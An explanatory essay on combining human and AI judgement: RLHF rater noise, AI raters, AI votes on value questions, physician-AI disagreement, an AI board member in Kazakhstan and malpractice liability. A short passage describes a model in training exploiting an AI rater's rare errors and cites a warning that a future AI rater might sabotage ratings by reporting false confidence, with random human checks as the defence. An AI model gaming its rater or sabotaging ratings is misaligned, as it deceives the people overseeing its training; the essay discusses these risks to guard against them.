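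Some disagreement among raters is noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often give a rating without having a settled opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Those raters' inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so their errors did not cancel out as random errors tend to. In experiments reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), people failed to notice when researchers had swapped their stated preferences. AI judges were an imperfect replacement because they relied on superficial cues.

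A developer can separate some of the noise from real disagreement by asking the same people again after a week. Someone who raises the same specific objection twice probably means it. Discarding that person's answer for being in the minority would make the label tidier but remove real disagreement from the data.

How to handle a lasting disagreement depends on why the developer asked for the raters' opinions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three purposes: raters may be extending the developer's own judgement to more cases, giving evidence about a question, or exercising an authority of their own over how the model behaves. Weighting raters by accuracy makes sense if they are giving evidence, but not if they have authority, just as it would not make sense to weight votes that way in an election.

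### What people add when the AI is the better judge

A developer may have reason to keep human raters even when an AI rater is more accurate on average, because training can turn a rare rating error into a common one. A model in training tries many kinds of answer and moves towards those that score well. If the AI rater wrongly rewards one unusual kind of bad answer, the model may learn to produce it all the time. Jain and colleagues suggest that a mixed panel could be harder to exploit, because a bad answer would have to score well with two judges that have different weaknesses.

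This works only if people see some of the answers the AI is confidently wrong about. Routing by confidence keeps those answers away from people, but a random sample can include them. Suppose the AI rater makes the same confident mistake on one answer in a hundred. If people check 300 answers at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one contains the mistake. If people recognise it only half the time, they need to check about 600 for the same chance of catching it. A developer can manage that many checks even if it uses AI for millions of ratings.

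Random checks also help if the AI rater can't be trusted. Jain and colleagues warn that a future AI might sabotage the ratings. Such an AI could report high confidence in the ratings it wanted nobody to check, so people should choose some cases to check without consulting it. It will also become harder to tell whether the AI or the human raters are right when they disagree, because researchers may no longer have experts whose answers can serve as a standard.

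Another reason, according to Bridgers and colleagues, is that an AI can't be aligned with human values unless people endorse what it does. A reader of their post replied that people are inconsistent and often wrong about their own values. A sufficiently capable AI could predict what a committee of people would decide and use the prediction as feedback, so the committee would never need to meet.

Bridgers and colleagues accept that quick ratings can be a poor guide to what people value. They suggest that people could deliberate over a series of questions. An AI would then draft rules for its own behaviour and show how they would apply in practice. The people would criticise the draft, and the AI could point out where their criticisms contradicted what they had said before. Bridgers and colleagues also ask how anyone would know that the AI's predictions about the imaginary committee were accurate.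 The only convincing test is to hold some real meetings and compare the results with the predictions, and to keep doing so, since people's values change.

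## Should an AI vote on matters of value, and who answers for the result?

A developer can check an AI's prediction of what a committee will decide by asking the committee, but there is no comparable way to check whether the committee decided well. Most methods of weighting votes don't make sense without such a check.

Suppose the registry agrees to release its records, which ends the factual dispute about the grant, but the funder has money for only one project. The project under review would slightly improve treatment for 10,000 patients, while a rival proposal would transform the lives of 200 people with a rare disease. The log-odds weight ln(p/(1−p)) can't be calculated for this choice, because p is the share of cases a judge gets right and there are no right answers to count here.

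The funder could replace p with something it can count, such as how often each judge sided with the majority in the past. But suppose C often argues for rare-disease projects and agreed with the majority in only 40 of 100 past decisions. C's weight would be ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, so the formula would count C's vote against the project C supports. An AI that had learned to predict the majority's choice 95% of the time would get a weight of 2.94 for repeating what the panel usually thinks.

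### Evidence, stakes and mandates

A doctor's vote that a scan shows a tumour is evidence about the scan, so better doctors' votes deserve more weight. When residents vote on closing their street to traffic, each vote also expresses a stake in the result. A resident who is bad at forecasting traffic gets the same vote as a neighbour who is a traffic engineer, because both have to live with the decision.

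An AI can supply evidence for a decision, but philosophers disagree about whether it could have a stake in the outcome, which would require that things can go well or badly for the AI itself. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that this is a realistic possibility for some systems in the near future. Sceptics reply that when a language model writes about its preferences, it is reproducing the way people write about theirs. Even an AI with interests would have little at stake in most grant decisions. Giving each AI a vote would also be easy to abuse, because an operator could run a thousand copies.

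Like an AI, many people who vote on panels have no personal stake in the result. A grant reviewer or an appeal judge who stood to gain from it would have to withdraw. Panel members vote because somebody with authority appointed them, and an organisation could appoint an AI in the same way. So for most panels, the practical question is whether the organisation should do this.

One answer is to ask the AI only factual sub-questions. It would estimate how many patients each project would help and by how much, while the reviewers would decide what those benefits are worth. The funder could later check the estimates and weight them by accuracy. Keeping the AI to factual questions also limits the harm from an unnoticed leaning. A popular AI that gave little weight to rare diseases could affect every panel in the country, while a reviewer with the same leaning affects one panel.

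The main objection is that facts and values are hard to separate. To estimate how much a treatment helps, the AI has to make an assumption about whether a year of life in severe pain counts as a full year. The reviewers can set such definitions themselves, or ask for results under several of them, but only if they notice there is a choice.

One argument for giving the AI a vote is that people apply their own principles unevenly, especially late in a long meeting, and an AI might be more consistent. But an AI can be consistently unfair. The panel could get much of the benefit without giving the AI a vote if the AI pointed out an earlier case that the panel had decided differently and left the reviewers to judge whether the two cases were alike.

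An AI could also vote on behalf of absent people, such as future patients, though they did not choose it and can't dismiss it. If its vote rests on a prediction of what they would want, that prediction is evidence, and the funder can test part of it by asking some current patients.

A better argument is that a vote makes the AI's influence visible. When an AI only advises, nobody can tell how far its opinion has shaped the views of the people who read it, but in the opening example anyone can see that the AI's score put the proposal above the funding line. Still, the funder could publish the AI's score beside the reviewers' scores without counting it. So the case for counting an AI's vote on values is fairly weak, unless the people with authority over the decision choose to share that authority and know what the AI tends to favour.

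### Who chooses the rule?

An AI without a vote can still settle a question of value if the panel lets it decide how to combine the people's votes. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested this with cases like the following, in which two people rate five options from 0 to 10:

| Option | First person | Second person | Total | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
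| B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

C has the highest total, but D is best for the worst-off person, who gets a 4 instead of a 1. Everyone's preferences are known and nobody has made a mistake, so more information about the ratings won't help. The choice depends on whether a 9 for one person makes up for a 1 for the other.

A funder that averages its reviewers' scores has already chosen the highest-total rule over the worst-off rule, because the option with the highest average always has the highest total. Switching to the worst-off rule would not prevent people from exaggerating. If the second person gave 0 to everything except C, C would win under both rules. If the first person instead gave D a 10 and everything else a 0, D would win under both.

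Du gave three language models 1,200 such conflicts, half with invented ratings and half built from real film ratings. When the request did not mention who should decide how to combine the ratings, the models recommended a single option 93 to 98% of the time. When users said they wanted to keep that decision, the models picked an option in one of 3,600 replies. They nearly always explained which approach led to which option and asked the user to choose. When users told the models to decide, the models always did.

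The models favoured different rules. The table shows how often their recommendations matched the highest total, and nearly all the others matched the worst-off rule:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented ratings, no instruction about who decides | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Invented ratings, model told to decide | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Film ratings, no instruction about who decides | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
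| Film ratings, model told to decide | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

In the example above, GPT and Qwen chose C when told to decide, and Claude chose D. A couple's choice of AI company could therefore determine which of them gave way. All three models applied either rule perfectly when Du named it, so they were not making arithmetic mistakes. But they did not seem to hold a settled principle, because they changed their choice in 8 to 20% of cases when they got the identical request again.

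Real panels have more members and argue in words, so these percentages may not carry over. But the models asked the users when a short instruction told them to, and any panel can easily add such an instruction as a precaution. The panel then has to choose a rule itself, preferably before seeing which option each rule would select.

### Is the AI a physician's peer?

Medical ethicists have asked a related question about authority: what should a physician do when an AI disagrees? In a 2022 paper, the philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed a "rule of disagreement", under which the physician in charge makes a diagnosis and the AI gives a second opinion. If they agree, the physician goes ahead, and if not, the hospital asks another physician for an opinion.

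The steps resemble those of the tie-breaking rule, which is more accurate than a majority of three people if the AI is better than a person. Kempt and Nagel are also concerned with responsibility. A physician who acts alone in overruling the AI may take all the blame if the AI was right, while one who defers to it has to defend a diagnosis they don't believe. A colleague can examine the reasons on both sides and share responsibility for the result.

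Settling a case when the AI agrees with the physician makes sense for accuracy, since decisions are much more doubtful when the two disagree. But disagreement also means waiting for a colleague, which a busy physician can avoid by adopting the AI's diagnosis. The hospital should therefore record the physician's own diagnosis before showing them the AI's.

How much the AI's disagreement should worry the physician depends partly on whether the AI is an epistemic peer, meaning that it is as well informed about the question as the physician and as good at judging it. On one influential view, peers who disagree should both become much less confident, because neither has good reason to assume the other made the mistake. Suppose the physician and the AI are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent. Each is then right in half of their disagreements. If the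 AI is instead right 90% of the time, it is better described as a superior than a peer, and the physician is right in only 31% of their disagreements.

Philosophers who hesitate to call an AI a peer usually have concerns beyond its accuracy. Two physicians who disagree can question each other until they find the observation or assumption behind their disagreement. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens argued in 2020 that a physician often can't do this with an opaque algorithm, which makes it hard to tell who is wrong and may undermine the physician's authority. Current language models can give reasons, but those reasons may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The AI may also lack evidence that the physician has from examining the patient.

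A physician has enough reason to take the AI's disagreement seriously if the AI has a good record on similar cases, even if it cannot explain its reasoning. But that record does not enable the AI to answer to the patient's family for the decision.

There is no record of an AI's accuracy on questions of value like the one for its diagnoses. The philosopher Adam Elga observed in 2007 that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected moral questions too, so neither regards the other as an equally good judge. A physician who thinks an AI gives too little weight to a patient's wish to die at home is in the same position. The AI's success with diagnoses doesn't show which of them is right about how much weight that wish deserves.

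### Two people to confirm a match

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires human confirmation when AI is used for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on camera with a database to find out who people are. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The two-person requirement does not cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, as a passport gate does. EU or national law can also set it aside as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. This is a large exception, since a false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. Amendments agreed in 2026 moved the requirement's start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

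Under this rule, the AI and both people must agree before anyone acts. Suppose a system produces 100 false matches, and each person would wrongly confirm 20% of them. If the two people judge independently, 4 false matches get through. If the second person sees the first person's confirmation and copies it half the time, 12 get through. The article requires separate verification but does not require that the second person be unaware of the first one's answer. Both people also see the AI's proposed match before they judge it, which may sway them in the same direction.

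The rule requires at least two identifiable people to confirm a match, so after a wrongful detention a court can ask them why they confirmed it. The rule does not help with people the system fails to recognise, because nobody reviews those cases.

### An AI on the board

On 2 October 2025, Kazakhstan's $96 billion sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in *First in the Region* that an AI called SKAI had become a "digital independent member" of its board with voting rights. SKAI uses a Kazakh language model and analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008. Marabai reports in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that SKAI can vote on strategic, financial and governance matters.

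The board decides by simple majority, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. When SKAI joined, the board had six human members, so SKAI's vote could settle a three–three split. At the end of 2025 the board had seven human members, so SKAI's vote could turn a four–three majority into a tie. SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held in 2025 after its election. The fund's account of that year lists each member's attendance but not how anyone voted, so outsiders can't tell whether SKAI changed any decision.

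SKAI's known contributions look more like an analyst's than a director's. At its first meeting, it reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% to 721 billion tenge, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). It could have done this without a vote. An investment company in Abu Dhabi gave its own AI, Aiden Insight, an observer seat, which lets it offer analysis during meetings.

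SKAI's legal standing is doubtful. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, points out that Kazakhstan's company law allows only natural persons (human beings) to be directors. The fund replied to a shareholders' association by citing a special law under which its sole shareholder, the government, elects the board. Ospanov notes that this law establishes who chooses the directors but has no provision for non-human directors.

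SKAI also can't sign a ballot, and the board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee ballot. If an employee signs for it, a court might treat this as delegation by a director, which the law forbids. If the board broke the rules in making a decision, a director who missed the meeting or voted against the decision can challenge it in court, and so can a shareholder if it harmed their interests or the company's. The government is unlikely to challenge its own appointment, but Ospanov advises investors to seek written promises of compensation in case a court annuls a decision that SKAI took part in.

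The fund has described SKAI's position inconsistently. Its notice to the stock exchange called SKAI an independent director. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, from its 2025 sustainability report, lists SKAI as a board member but counts only four people as independent directors.

Little news about SKAI's work has appeared since. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Olzhas Bektenov chairs Samruk-Kazyna Board of Directors meeting* (2026), an official account of a meeting on the fund's results up to July, does not mention SKAI. On 12 November 2026, the security service announced that it had detained Nurlan Zhakupov, the fund's chief executive, on suspicion of corruption, according to Radio Azattyq's *В Казахстане по подозрению в коррупции задержали главу «Самрук-Казына» и железнодорожной компании*. Zhakupov had called SKAI's appointment "a quantum leap", but no report has linked the case to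 SKAI.

The government appointed a new chief executive of Samruk Kazyna on 1 December. Kemelova (2026), in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, reports that President Tokayev criticised ineffective boards of directors the same day and ordered a plan to reform the fund within a month. He also said the fund had been on the wrong track from the beginning, according to Aq Zhaiyq's *«Встал не на те рельсы и поехал в обратную сторону»*. If he is right, the board's decisions since 2008 are a poor guide for an AI meant to improve on them.

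If a decision that SKAI supported loses money, nobody can sue SKAI or make it pay, because it has no legal personality. Responsibility would have to fall on people, such as the other directors, the staff who chose the information SKAI received, or the government that elected it. It is less clear whose vote it was than it would be with a human director.

### The cost of disagreeing

Doctors have the opposite problem, because they may have to answer for a decision they were not really free to make. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes research in which mock jurors considered invented malpractice cases. The main study, published in 2025, had more than 1,300 participants. In one case a radiologist missed a brain bleed, and in the other a lung cancer.

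When the AI flagged the abnormality and the radiologist rejected its finding, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the first case and 78.7% in the second. In both cases, a smaller share did so when the AI also missed the abnormality. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something the AI had found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

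These people were judging hypothetical cases, and there are few real precedents. But doctors may change their behaviour before any court rules on the question. In the earlier scan example, a miss was nine times as bad as a false alarm, so a biopsy was worthwhile when the chance of a tumour was above 10%. If fear of a lawsuit leads a doctor to treat a miss as 49 times as bad once the AI has flagged a scan, the doctor's threshold falls to 2%. If 100 flagged scans each have a 5% chance of showing a tumour, the doctor will then order biopsies for all of them. The biopsies will find about 5 tumours, but about 95 will be needless, which is too many by the hospital's own standard.

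The doctor in this example can still override the AI but no longer does, so the AI's alarms always prevail. The hospital continues to pay for a human judgement, and the doctor still takes the blame. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins University researchers who found that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

Some pressure to take alarms seriously could help patients, since doctors do dismiss correct findings, as the arbitrators in London did. But a court hears only about the alarms that turned out to be right, not the many false ones that the same doctor correctly dismissed. This may be why fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when told the AI's error rate. A hospital could help its doctors by recording how often the AI's alarms prove false on its own patients.

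How a doctor uses the AI also affects how jurors see a mistake. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Nearly 75% thought a radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for one who read it twice. The mistake and the harm to the patient were the same in both cases. A second reading takes time, though, and could become a routine that doctors follow mainly to protect themselves.

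In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and publish data on how their products perform. A shield that protected doctors who followed a wrong AI but not those who rejected a correct one would give doctors another reason to defer to the AI. For doctors to have a meaningful right to override the AI, the shield would also have to protect a doctor who examined the AI's finding, recorded a sound reason for rejecting it and turned out to be wrong.
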